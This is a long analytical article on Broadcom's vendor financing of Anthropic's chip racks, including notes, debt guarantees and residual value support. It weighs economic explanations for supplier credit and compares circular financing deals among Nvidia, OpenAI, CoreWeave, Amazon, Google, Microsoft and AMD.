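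The October vehicle's larger junior layer makes each dollar of Broadcom's guarantee safer. Senior debt is 87 percent of the June vehicle's borrowing and 69 percent of the October vehicle's financing. If the racks cost about as much as each vehicle borrows, the June racks can lose 13 percent of their price before Broadcom pays anything, and the October racks can lose 31 percent. If a vehicle defaulted before repaying any debt and its racks sold for 40 percent of their cost, Broadcom would pay 54 cents for each dollar of senior debt in the June vehicle and 42 cents in the October one. Its total payment would still be larger for the October vehicle, at about $18 billion against $16 billion, because that vehicle is much bigger.

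The companies described Blackstone as the only provider of the "committed portion" of the extra junior money, which suggests that other investors may still have to supply the rest. The $19.5 billion might also include some equity. The companies did not publish the interest rates, so it is not yet clear whether lenders charged Anthropic more or less for unsupported debt than they had in June.

In June, Broadcom tied its backstop to a default by the customer. For October it promised "residual value support", but the announcement doesn't state what would trigger a payment or how the amount would be calculated. In ordinary leasing, the residual value is what the equipment is worth when the lease ends, whether or not the tenant has paid. Suppose the rent repaid all but $10 billion of the senior debt by the end of the lease, and the lenders counted on selling the racks to recover the rest. If the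 racks sold for $4 billion, Broadcom might owe $6 billion even though Anthropic had never missed a payment. If the October support works like the June backstop, Broadcom would owe nothing in that case.

Broadcom reported the transaction to the Securities and Exchange Commission the next day in an 8-K, the form US companies use to disclose major events. According to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026), Broadcom filed under Item 2.03, which covers new financial obligations, including those from off-balance-sheet arrangements. That heading fits a guarantee of an SPV's debt, but it covers many kinds of obligation and doesn't establish when Broadcom would have to pay. The $43.5 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of the most the support could cost, though it rests on unnamed sources. The $29 billion for June comes from Broadcom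 itself.

### How the notes and the vehicles fit together

A vehicle needs cash to pay its lenders interest and principal. If Anthropic paid its rent to a vehicle with a note, someone else would have to provide that cash. Broadcom does not mention the notes or say who would provide the cash in its footnote on the June backstop, nor do the companies in the October announcement.

The problem probably never comes up, because the notes cover only fees owed to Broadcom, and so the notes and the vehicles apply to different racks. Broadcom's description of the June deal supports this reading. Broadcom arranged for its partner to "take on" agreements to buy racks, along with the related leases to the customer. This suggests the leases existed before the vehicle did, probably with Broadcom as the lessor. When a vehicle takes over a lease, Broadcom stops collecting that rent, and Anthropic can no longer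 pay it in notes.

If that is right, the notes and the vehicles are alternatives, and every rack that a vehicle buys leaves less rent for the notes to cover. Anthropic's total lease commitment of $125.2 billion allows a rough check. At the June interest rates, the October vehicle would need about $76 billion of rent over five years to repay its lenders, and the June vehicle needs about $41 billion, or about $117 billion in total. If Anthropic's commitment includes the rent for both vehicles, only about $8 billion is left for Broadcom to collect directly, and Anthropic could never use anything close to $42 billion of notes. If it includes the October vehicle's rent but not the June vehicle's, about $49 billion is left, which is enough to use all the notes.

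The companies agreed on the notes in March, before either vehicle existed, so the $42 billion limit may date from when Broadcom expected to lease out more of the racks itself. The estimate also assumes the rent repays all the debt. If the lenders expect to recover part of their money through resale, the vehicles need less rent and the notes could cover more.

Broadcom, or a financing partner that it has the right to designate, could also accept a note from Anthropic and pay the vehicle in cash. The vehicle's lenders would still be paid. If Broadcom paid, it would be preventing a default on debt that it had guaranteed, and in return it would hold a note from the company that couldn't pay. Nothing in the published terms shows that the companies planned this, and the restriction of the notes to fees owed to Broadcom suggests that they didn't.

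Even if Anthropic can't use the notes to pay a vehicle's rent, they can free up cash for it. Suppose that in a bad quarter Anthropic owed $2 billion each to Broadcom and a vehicle, but had only $2 billion in cash to spare. Without the notes, it would have to default on one of them. With the notes, it could give Broadcom a $2 billion note and pay the vehicle in cash. The vehicle's lenders would get their money on time, and Broadcom wouldn't have to pay on its guarantee. If Anthropic recovered, this would work out well for everyone. If it failed a year later, Broadcom would have to pay on the guarantee, though on a somewhat smaller debt, and would also hold a $2 billion note that Anthropic might never repay.

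## Why a supplier finances its customer

Broadcom could avoid these losses by asking for cash and leaving the lending to banks. Economists have studied for decades why suppliers so often lend to their customers. Much of their evidence comes from small firms, farm machinery and car loans, which are very different from a $125.2 billion lease of AI chips, so it can't establish why Broadcom's managers chose to lend. But the mechanisms are simple enough to check against Broadcom's disclosures about its business.

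### What counts as vendor financing

Broadcom provides vendor financing when it extends credit itself, by accepting a note as payment for rent, and when it supports other lenders' credit, by guaranteeing a vehicle's debt.

Taken literally, "vendor financing" also covers a plumber's bill due in 30 days. *Trade Credit* (Petersen and Rajan, 1996) describes typical retail terms, under which the customer gets 2 percent off for paying within 10 days or pays the full price by day 30. Giving up the discount means paying 2 percent to borrow for 20 days, an annual rate of more than 40 percent, so a firm that can borrow from a bank will normally pay early. Such terms save both sides from having to settle up at every delivery, but they are too short to help a customer buy a machine that takes five years to pay for itself. "Vendor financing" usually means credit that lasts long enough to help with such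 a purchase.

Cheap credit can amount to a price cut. Suppose Anthropic issues a $1 billion note at 9 percent and repays $1.56 billion after five years. If it would otherwise have had to borrow at 12 percent, that repayment is worth about $864 million today, so Broadcom has given it a discount of nearly 14 percent. If Anthropic could have borrowed at 7 percent, the repayment is worth about $1.10 billion, and Anthropic has paid extra. (Both figures leave out Broadcom's possible gain from converting the note into shares.)

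Sellers often prefer offering credit to cutting the price. In Leasing Life's *Vendor finance opportunities pitfalls*, John Rees of Société Générale Equipment Finance advises manufacturers that when a cash buyer asks for 20 percent off, they should never answer the discount question, but ask what the customer is trying to achieve. *Cheap Trade Credit and Competition in Downstream Markets* (Giannetti, Serrano-Velarde and Tarantino, 2018) gives a more precise reason. A discount on every unit makes the next unit cheaper too, so a powerful customer expands at the expense of the supplier's other customers. Credit can be limited to a fixed amount, so once Anthropic had used its $42 billion of notes, it would have to pay the full price in cash for any further chips. This could matter to Broadcom because it also sells to Google, OpenAI and Meta, which compete with Anthropic. However, the argument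 applies to cheap credit, and it is not obvious that a 9 percent rate qualifies.

A seller can also take back the benefit of easy credit by charging more for the goods. Argyle, Nadauld and colleagues (2018), in *The Capitalization of Consumer Financing into Durable Goods Prices*, found that one extra year to repay a car loan raised the price of a given car by 2.8 percent. We can't tell whether Broadcom's credit is a discount without knowing what Anthropic pays for the chips, and Anthropic redacted the price of each pod.

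An equity investment has no repayment date, and the company that receives the money can usually spend it as it likes. Broadcom made an equity investment when it bought Class N shares alongside the IPO. That purchase isn't credit, so it isn't vendor financing, even if Anthropic spends the money on Broadcom's chips. A convertible note starts as credit and becomes equity only if it converts.

### How a high margin pays for bad debts

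Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and sells for $100 on credit. The supplier gains $60 if the customer pays and loses $40 if it doesn't. Ignoring interest and resale value, the expected profit is $100 × *p* − $40, where *p* is the chance of payment, so the supplier breaks even when *p* is 40 percent.

A bank that lends the customer $100 for the same chip risks $100. At 9 percent interest, it needs about a 92 percent chance of repayment to break even.

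| Chance of payment | Supplier's expected result, no interest | Bank's expected result at 9% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | −$56 |
| 70% | +$30 | −$24 |
| 95% | +$55 | +$4 |

If the supplier could repossess the chip and resell it for $20, it would break even at a 25 percent chance of payment.

In Brennan, Maksimovic and Zechner's 1988 theory of vendor financing, as summarised in *Captive Finance and the Coase Conjecture* (Murfin and Pratt, 2014), a supplier uses financing to charge rich and poor customers different prices. Rich customers pay the list price in cash. Poor ones get credit that a bank would refuse them, so the supplier can sell to them without cutting its price for everybody. *Seller Financing of Consumer Durables* (Sen, 1998) showed that a monopolist can gain this way even when it lends well below the market rate.

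The evidence is mixed but mostly favourable. Using a survey of 3,404 small US firms with financial data for 1987, Petersen and Rajan found that firms with higher gross margins (the share of the price left after the direct cost of the goods) had lent their customers more. Customers owed a firm with a 35 percent margin about 1.5 percent of sales more than they owed a firm with no margin, a large difference given that the median firm was owed 3.9 percent. *Emergence of captive finance companies and risk segmentation* (2008) reports, from US credit-bureau data, that borrowers were less likely to repay loans from manufacturers' finance companies than similar bank loans, as we would expect if manufacturers accept customers whom banks turn away. However, Dass, Kale and Nanda (2010) point out that suppliers with more market power tend to give less credit, although they should have the most to gain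 from an extra sale.

Broadcom has high margins. On its September 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Amie Thuener first put the semiconductor business's gross margin at about 76 percent and later corrected it to 67 percent, according to Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. At 67 percent, a chip that sells for $100 costs Broadcom $33, so it breaks even if the chance of payment is 33 percent. But this margin is an average across everything from TPUs to broadband chips, and Thuener said that XPUs pull the company's margin down, partly because they contain more and more memory. If the margin on XPUs were 45 percent, Broadcom would need a 55 percent chance of payment, which is still far less than a bank would need.

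The calculation only works if the financed chip is an extra sale. If another customer would pay $100 in cash for it, selling it on credit to a risky customer puts the whole $100 at risk, and the supplier has no advantage over the bank. Broadcom may have customers with cash waiting for its chips, in which case its high margins are no reason to lend. Hock Tan, its chief executive, said on the call that demand exceeded the supply it had secured for fiscal 2027, which should bring in about $115 billion of AI revenue.

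Some of the excess demand for Broadcom's chips may come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two customers for which it arranges financing. Broadcom can't sell a chip designed for one customer to another, though it could redirect some factory capacity and memory given enough time. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Google, which says it is short of chips, wasn't taking more. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, talked about Anthropic and OpenAI instead.

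### Betting on the customer's growth

A supplier may also lend for the sake of later orders. Petersen and Rajan call the value of those future profits an "implicit equity stake", since the supplier gains from the customer's survival without owning shares. They found that among firms losing money, those with larger losses got more credit from suppliers if they were still growing, but not if they were shrinking.

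Broadcom gives a similar explanation. Thuener said the financing helps the two labs "bridge the gap" between their current cash flow and the large upfront investments they have to make. Tan compared the labs to two geniuses in Outer Mongolia who need to go to college. He said Broadcom's four other XPU customers can fund their own purchases, and that each gigawatt of computing could bring a lab $30 billion in annual revenue.

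The future orders are large enough to make this plausible. Tan expects Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of new TPUs in 2027 and another 10 in 2028. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated from Tan's forecasts that Broadcom takes in $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. The 10 gigawatts in 2028 would bring in $110 billion to $120 billion. At a 50 percent gross margin, for example, Broadcom's gross profit would be $55 billion to $60 billion, more than the full $42 billion principal of the notes.

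But Broadcom only makes that profit if Anthropic pays for the 2028 chips. If Broadcom has to finance those too, it is justifying the first loan with profit from sales that depend on a second. Eventually, Claude's users have to pay enough to cover Anthropic's bills.

### What Broadcom knows and what it can take back

Suppliers may be better placed than banks to lend to their own customers. Petersen and Rajan give three reasons. A supplier learns about a customer's financial health from its orders, often before a bank would. It can stop deliveries if the customer doesn't pay. And it may already have a network for selling goods that it repossesses.

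Their data support at least part of this. A firm's relationships with banks had almost no effect on how much credit suppliers offered it, which suggests that suppliers relied on their own information. Suppliers also offered much less credit in industries where customers hold mostly finished goods, which are harder for a supplier to take back and resell. For example, a miller can sell a baker's unused flour to another baker, but can't do so after it has been made into bread.

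Broadcom probably knows things about Anthropic that a bank doesn't, such as how many racks it wants next year and how quickly it can put them to work. This advantage has shrunk since Anthropic's accounts became public in October. Broadcom's willingness to take a risk on Anthropic could still reassure other lenders. Burkart, Ellingsen and Giannetti (2004), in *What You Sell is what You Lend?*, found that firms with supplier credit could borrow from lenders who knew relatively little about them. If Broadcom provides a guarantee, though, those lenders can rely on its money and don't have to care much about its judgement.

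Petersen and Rajan note that a supplier's threat to stop deliveries is most credible when the customer accounts for a small part of its sales. Anthropic's 5 gigawatts would be about half of the 10 that Rasgon counted across Broadcom's customers for 2027. Cutting off Anthropic would therefore hurt Broadcom badly too, which makes the threat less credible.

Resale is more complicated for Broadcom than for a tractor maker, which can send a repossessed tractor to any of its dealers. Google owns the TPU's architecture and software, so Broadcom would probably need Google's cooperation to place used racks with a new customer. But Broadcom has been delivering Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, to both Google and Anthropic, so Google already runs the same chips on a large scale. Tan also said that TPUs can run other labs' models. Broadcom is therefore better placed than a bank to find a new user,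 but Google won't have to offer much if it is the only serious candidate.

### Credit that can't be spent elsewhere

*In-Kind Finance* (Burkart and Ellingsen, 2004) starts from the observation that borrowers can misuse cash more easily than goods. Suppose a firm can turn $100 of steel into products worth $150, repay $100 and keep $50. If a bank lends it $100 in cash, the owner could spend the money on something that is worth $70 to them and leaves nothing for the bank. The bank refuses to lend because the owner would prefer the $70 to the $50. If a supplier delivers $100 of steel on credit, the owner might get only $20 by quietly reselling it. The owner would then rather make the products and keep $50, so the supplier can safely lend.

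The notes fit this idea in form, because Anthropic can use them only for rent. But this restriction is weak, since the notes free up cash that Anthropic can spend on other things. It also doesn't limit how Anthropic uses the chips. Burkart and Ellingsen count anything that lowers the lender's expected return as misuse, and Anthropic could use its computing time for a risky training run instead of serving paying customers.

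The theory also predicts that supplier credit will be short-term, because its advantage disappears once the customer has turned inputs such as steel into products that are easy to sell. Anthropic can sell the output of its chips almost immediately, but it might not repay a note for years. The theory doesn't explain Broadcom's guarantees either, because a financing vehicle that can only buy racks, and receives its money as they arrive, gives any lender the same protection from misuse.

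### Protecting the price of old machines

A supplier that lends against its own machines loses money if their price falls. *Who Finances Durable Goods and Why It Matters* (Murfin and Pratt, 2019) argues that this risk can help the supplier by making customers more confident that the machines will keep their value.

The argument builds on a problem that the economist Ronald Coase described in 1972. The maker of a long-lasting machine competes with its own future output. If customers expect it to sell many more machines next year, they will pay less today. In their 2014 draft, Murfin and Pratt model this problem for a monopolist whose machines cost nothing to make and last two years. For illustration, suppose a year's use of a machine is worth $100 minus $1 for every machine in existence.

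If the maker could make a believable promise to build 50 machines and then stop, a year's use of a machine would be worth $50 in both years, so it could sell each machine for $100 and earn $5,000. Without that promise, buyers expect more machines next year, and the best the maker can do is sell 40 now at $90 and 30 later at $30, for a total of $4,500.

Lending makes the promise believable. Suppose the maker sells 50 machines for $100 each, taking $50 per machine in cash and lending the buyer the other $50. If it built 10 more the next year, the price would fall to $40, and the earlier buyers would owe $50 on a machine worth $40. They would hand their machines back, and the maker would lose $10 on each of the 50, or $500. The new machines would bring in only $400, so the maker doesn't build them.

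Murfin and Pratt tested the idea on construction and farm equipment. Models that manufacturers financed more heavily lost value more slowly, but only in markets where the manufacturers had power over prices. Part of the difference seemed to come from those models being better built.

This explanation probably fits Broadcom worst. The June vehicle's racks originally cost roughly $35 billion. If they lost another 10 percent of that amount in value, Broadcom's payment after a default could rise by $3.5 billion. If the chance of default were 10 percent, the expected cost would be $350 million. By comparison, Broadcom expects $230 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2028, much of it from newer chips that would make the old ones less valuable. It has already started shipping Google a successor to Ironwood.

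Anthropic also differs from the buyers in the model, who default as soon as their machines are worth less than they owe. It needs its racks in order to earn money, and a default could make years of rent due at once. Broadcom couldn't protect the racks' value alone even if it wanted to, because Nvidia would keep releasing faster chips and MediaTek, another chip designer, is working on its own version of the TPU for Google.

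### Pressure on the seller

Some suppliers lend because they are in trouble. Petersen and Rajan were surprised to find that small firms with losses and falling sales gave customers more credit, perhaps to keep sales up. *Credit Fire Sales*, a study of more than a million European used-car loans, found that carmakers short of funding shifted sales towards riskier borrowers. Broadcom doesn't fit this pattern. For the quarter that ended around the start of August 2026, it reported record operating income of $20.1 billion and free cash flow of $13.7 billion.

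Competition is a more likely reason. In the Reuters story that KSL carried on October 1, Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, said that Nvidia was putting a massive amount of its balance sheet into financing, and that Broadcom "is having to follow suit". On this view, Broadcom might prefer that nobody offered financing, but it can't risk being the only supplier that doesn't.

Suppose two chipmakers compete to sell ten racks. Each makes $60 on a rack it sells for cash and $45, after expected bad debts, on a rack it finances. If neither offers financing, each sells five racks and makes $300. If only one does, it sells eight and makes $360, while the other sells two and makes $120. If both do, each sells five and makes $225. Each therefore makes more by offering financing, whatever the other does, though both would make more if neither offered it.

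Anthropic also uses Nvidia's processors and Amazon's chips, so it has alternatives. Arya suggested on the call that the companies funding the labs might decide which chips the labs use, and noted that some of them had links to Nvidia. Tan conceded that the labs rely on other companies' cloud services for now, but said they would eventually run their own data centres. Financing may therefore help Broadcom keep a competitor from choosing its customers' chips.

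Tan also claimed that a custom chip can match a graphics processor at less than half the cost. If so, Nvidia would have to offer far more than a slightly lower interest rate to win Anthropic's order. Broadcom's June guarantee saved at most about $660 million a year in interest on the largest layer of debt, a small amount compared with the $35 billion cost of the racks. But a customer that can't raise the money for the cheaper chip can't buy it, so Nvidia might win the order just by making financing available.

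### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing number is the cash price Google pays for the same chips. If Anthropic pays the same price and gets credit below the rate other lenders would charge, the credit is a discount for a customer with less money. If Anthropic pays more, Broadcom may be charging for the credit through the price of the chips. A fee for the guarantee would also be part of what the credit costs. For example, Google received rights to acquire shares in the data-centre developer TeraWulf in return for supporting one of its leases, according to Epoch AI.

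Broadcom's order records would show whether the financing added to its sales. If it turned away cash customers to supply Anthropic on credit, a high margin on today's chips can't explain the financing. The hope of larger orders in 2028, or the fear of losing Anthropic to Nvidia, still could.

If Broadcom is bridging a temporary gap, its support should shrink as lenders get used to Anthropic. It covered 87 percent of the debt in June and about 69 percent of the financing in October, which is consistent with this, but two deals are too few to show a trend. Deals after the IPO will be a better test because Anthropic can now sell shares to the public and has many investors. If Broadcom still has to guarantee most of Anthropic's debt in 2027, either the gap is not so temporary or the guarantee serves another purpose.

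The competitive explanation is the hardest to check from outside, because the best evidence would be the offers Anthropic turned down. Goldberg's view would be stronger if Nvidia had offered credit shortly before March 2026 and Broadcom had then offered better terms, or if Anthropic had promised to buy a minimum share of its chips from Broadcom in return for the notes. If Nvidia cut back its financing and Broadcom kept lending on the same terms, competition would seem a much less important motive.

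## What makes a deal circular

Critics call Nvidia's and Broadcom's financing of AI developers circular because, they say, the companies are in effect paying for their own chips. People use the word for everything from instalment credit to fraud, so judging Broadcom's financing requires a narrower definition.

A deal is circular when money or credit from a supplier to a customer returns to the supplier as payment for its goods. Suppose an oven maker buys $900 of a bakery's shares, and the bakery spends the $900 on one of the maker's ovens. The maker has its $900 back and owns part of the bakery. If the oven cost $400 to make, the maker can report a $900 sale and a $500 profit. But it has $400 less cash than before, and no money has come in from outside the two companies.

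That deal is circular, but it isn't vendor financing, because the bakery owes nothing. If the maker had lent the $900, it would be both. All vendor credit is circular for a while. When a plumber gives a customer 30 days to pay, for example, only the plumber's own credit pays for the work at first. The deal stops being circular when the customer pays with money from somewhere else. For the plumber this takes a month and the sum is small, so nobody minds, but Broadcom might wait years for Anthropic to repay a note.

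A supplier's guarantee is a less obvious case because a bank provides the cash. But the bank relies on the supplier's credit when it lends, and the supplier receives the cash. Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of their processors and also buy shares in the customers who purchase them, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news report on the US Federal Reserve's November review of financial stability. The Fed calls this circular financing and thinks it may leave these companies far more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets show.

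A circular deal is different from a sham trade. In a sham trade, two oven makers could sell each other identical ovens for $900, leave both in their crates and each report $900 of sales. Some telecom companies did roughly this with network capacity around 2000. In a circular deal, the buyer may use the oven to bake bread every day, as Anthropic uses Broadcom's chips to run Claude. The supplier may still have made a bad investment, but it has delivered something useful.

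### Four tests

The first test is whether the supplier's money or credit funds the purchase. This is hard to observe directly because money from Amazon can't be distinguished from a pension fund's once both are in Anthropic's bank account. Dividing the supplier's total funding by the customer's total purchase commitments to that supplier gives a rough upper limit on the share the supplier funds. The true share is lower if the customer would have bought some of the goods anyway, but it can exceed this limit if the supplier's investment persuaded others to invest.

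Circularity also depends on whether the customer gets the money only if it buys from that supplier. If a chipmaker buys a customer's shares with no conditions attached, the customer may spend the cash on salaries or a rival's chips. With a credit line that can be used only to buy the chipmaker's own products, any money the customer draws goes back to the chipmaker.

The customer also needs outside income to repay what it owes. For an AI developer, this means money from users, which counts as end demand as long as the users didn't get it from the chip supplier. Selling new shares to the public also brings in outside money, but it isn't recurring income, and investors will want to see revenue before they provide more.

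A supplier may also gain when the customer's valuation rises, through shares, warrants or a right to convert debt. This gives the supplier a reason to keep the customer growing, but it doesn't make a deal circular by itself. It also means that one setback can reduce both the supplier's sales and the value of its investments. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, quotes an analyst who calls Nvidia "double exposed" for this reason.

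Whether a deal is circular depends on its funding and conditions. I would give the most weight to outside income, which determines how long the deal stays circular.

### The same racks, financed three ways

Suppose Anthropic wants $1 billion of TPU racks, which cost Broadcom $500 million to make. Anthropic will pay for them from its revenue over five years, and the price and interest rate will be the same no matter who finances the purchase.

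In the simplest version, a bank with no connection to Broadcom lends Anthropic the $1 billion. Broadcom receives the cash on delivery and has no further obligation. If Anthropic fails, the bank takes the loss. The sale isn't circular, and it is some evidence that Anthropic can pay, because a lender with nothing to gain from selling chips has decided that it probably can.

Now suppose the bank asks Broadcom to guarantee the loan. Broadcom still gets $1 billion on the first day, and as long as Anthropic pays, the later payments don't change either. But if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom bears the loss that the bank would have borne. The loan also no longer shows that the bank trusts Anthropic to repay, since the bank only needs to believe that Broadcom will. If the bank would have refused the loan without the guarantee, the sale happened only because of Broadcom's credit.

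In the last version there is no bank. Broadcom keeps the racks, leases them to Anthropic and accepts notes for the rent. No outside money reaches Broadcom until Anthropic repays the notes, or until Broadcom converts them and sells the shares. Until then, Broadcom has to cover the $500 million for the chips itself.

| | Unconnected bank | Bank with full guarantee | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's cash after delivery, less its costs | +$500 million | +$500 million | −$500 million |
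| Broadcom's result if Anthropic pays, before interest | +$500 million | +$500 million | +$500 million |
| Broadcom's result if Anthropic fails at once and the racks sell for $400 million | +$500 million | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| Bank's loss in that failure | $600 million | Nothing | No bank |
| Broadcom's gain if Anthropic's shares rise | None | None | Possible, through conversion |

Adding the guarantee changes who bears the loss, and replacing the bank with notes changes when the cash arrives.

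The June vehicle's interest rates show that real lenders would not offer the same terms in every version. If a higher rate had led Anthropic to lease fewer racks, Broadcom would have lost some sales.

### Broadcom and Anthropic

The two vehicles fall between the first two versions of the thought experiment. Together they plan to raise about $97.5 billion, and Broadcom supports roughly three quarters of it. Investors are providing the other quarter, about $24 billion, without a promise from Broadcom. These investors come closest to the unconnected bank, although the racks might not have sold without the debt Broadcom supports.

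Anthropic can use the notes only to pay its rent to Broadcom, so the credit depends entirely on the purchase. Unless Anthropic has issued some of the notes since its IPO, this circular funding has been promised but not provided.

Anthropic also has outside income. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the last reported quarter, according to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online map of financing deals between AI companies. The Broadcom lease averages $6.3 billion a quarter, so Anthropic isn't relying on Broadcom's money to pay for the lease, though these figures don't prove that it can pay all its bills.

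Broadcom and six other companies that make chips or sell computing supplied 22 percent of the cash Anthropic raised around its IPO, so that cash is less independent than it looks. Anthropic can spend the money on anything, which means it is only loosely tied to purchases from those companies. The shares Broadcom bought, like a right to convert the notes, let it gain if Anthropic's valuation rises.

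### Nvidia, OpenAI and CoreWeave

Nvidia's deals with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show how much an announcement can differ from a contract. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest "as much as $100 billion" in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). That agreement was a letter of intent, and the share purchase that OpenAI announced in February 2026 was for $30 billion.

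According to Francis, press reports in July put Nvidia's total financing for OpenAI at $600 billion and its possible guarantee at up to $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day on the news (Fortune, 2026). In August, Nvidia signed a smaller guarantee of up to $105 billion.

SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building the campus in Ohio for OpenAI. The guarantee covers certain lease and power payments, and the value of parts of the site, if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia (2026) said its support would secure the first 4.25 gigawatts of a planned 8, and in return the campus would host only Nvidia's computing equipment. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which had received $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank a few months earlier.

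This loop is longer than Broadcom's. Nvidia's credit helps pay for land, power and buildings, which Nvidia doesn't sell, and Nvidia benefits when somebody buys its chips to put in the buildings. The exclusivity clause still ties the support to Nvidia's sales.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, rejected the charge of circularity. "No. OpenAI will pay the lease," he wrote, as quoted in State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent*. OpenAI has also promised to reimburse Nvidia for any payments it makes under the guarantee, but if OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, it would probably struggle to reimburse Nvidia too. Still, Huang was right that the deal isn't circular if OpenAI pays from its own revenue, which had passed $25 billion a year by February, according to Epoch AI.

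Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25. Its maximum exposure was $118 billion, including $105 billion for the OpenAI campus, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The support takes effect gradually as construction proceeds.

Nvidia supports the sales of its customer CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's processors. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an order, initially worth $6.3 billion, that commits Nvidia until April 2032 to buying any capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others. Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026. If outside demand falls short, Nvidia has to buy the spare capacity, and part of the income CoreWeave uses to pay for its chips then comes from Nvidia itself.

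Nvidia may be moving towards financing from unconnected lenders. It has announced partnerships with Apollo, Blackstone and four other firms to bring more than $500 billion of outside money into AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements. The more of that money Nvidia has to guarantee, the less the partnerships would reduce circularity.

### The cloud companies and Anthropic

Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic and may invest $15 billion more, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which drew on Amazon's filings. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's investment on these purchases, it would cover at most a third of them. Anthropic could cover about the same share of its lease with Broadcom's notes.

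The remaining $15 billion becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so Anthropic gets the money as its bills come due. Google, by contrast, committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion immediately and the rest dependent on milestones, according to Nolan (2026) in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. Rijo found in the IPO exhibits that Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets. If Anthropic has to find paying customers before it gets that money, the funding depends partly on end demand. Anthropic redacted the targets, so it is unclear how hard they are to meet.

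Amazon made its first $8 billion of investments through convertible notes. These share a name with Broadcom's notes but were used differently, since Amazon paid cash that Anthropic could spend. Under their terms, an IPO converts the outstanding notes into nonvoting shares, so Amazon should now be a shareholder rather than a lender. After the IPO, any further draws on Amazon's facility take the form of common stock, subject to a cap on Amazon's stake that Rijo puts at 12 percent. Google held mostly ordinary equity, about 14 percent of the company, according to court documents that Nolan cites.

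Both companies have made large gains from Anthropic's valuation. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic preferred stock, nearly three times all the cash it had invested in Anthropic. It made these adjustments because other investors had paid a higher price for Anthropic's shares. Those investors were valuing a company whose growth depended partly on computing from Amazon.

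In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's investment could cover at most a sixth of that purchase. Nvidia's investment could also return to Nvidia as revenue, because Anthropic could spend it on Azure, and Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips for Azure. Together, the two investments could cover at most half of the purchase. Anthropic said its February 2026 funding round included a portion of the two companies' investments but did not say how much.

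Google also supports Anthropic by guaranteeing part of the rent for five data centres. Fluidstack, a data-centre company, leases the buildings from their developers and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them, according to Epoch AI. At one site in New York State, Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a payment towards the debt. Lenders to that site still charge 7.75 percent, which suggests that they don't regard Google's support as complete protection. Google profits from the TPUs inside the data centres, although it doesn't sell the buildings themselves.

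### AMD's rebate in shares

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors, offered its own shares to a customer, whereas other suppliers bought shares in their customers. In October 2025 it granted OpenAI warrants, which give it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's processors. The last stage also requires AMD's share price to reach $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth about $96 billion.

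The warrants work like a rebate. OpenAI has to fund the first chips some other way, but it could sell the shares it earns to buy more. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. The link between valuations is also reversed here, because OpenAI gains when AMD's share price rises, even if OpenAI's own order caused the rise, while AMD doesn't gain directly when OpenAI becomes more valuable.

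The amounts below are ceilings unless the table says that somebody has paid them.

| Supplier and customer | Announced or reported | Committed | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, Anthropic | $42 billion of notes; $97.5 billion for two vehicles | All the notes; support for about three quarters of the vehicles' funding | No notes expected before the IPO; October vehicle's deliveries start in 2027 |
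| Nvidia, OpenAI (shares) | $100 billion | $30 billion | The larger plan never became a contract |
| Nvidia, OpenAI (guarantee) | $250 billion | $105 billion | No payments by October 25 |
| Nvidia, CoreWeave | $6.3 billion order; $2 billion of shares | Same | Order runs until April 2032 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia, Anthropic | $5 billion and $10 billion | A portion paid by February | Both bought more shares alongside the IPO |
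| Amazon, Anthropic | $33 billion | $18 billion paid; $15 billion tied to deliveries | Notes due to convert at the IPO |
| Google, Anthropic | $40 billion | $10 billion at once; $30 billion tied to milestones | Anthropic has redacted the revenue targets |
| Google, Fluidstack | $50 billion building plan by Anthropic and Fluidstack | Partial support for projects with $15.2 billion of debt | Rent starts as buildings are finished |
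| AMD, OpenAI | Warrants for 160 million shares | Same, earned by deploying chips | First gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |

### Does the loop hold itself up?

In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, posted the day Anthropic's IPO closed, the economist Dean Baker (2026) makes the critics' case. He argues that Amazon and Google helped Anthropic pay them by giving it cash and by showing confidence that made other investors more willing to do the same. On this view, investment pays for chips, chip sales raise the supplier's profits and share price, and the supplier then has more to invest. Meanwhile, the customer raises money at a higher valuation, and the supplier records a gain on its shares in the customer.

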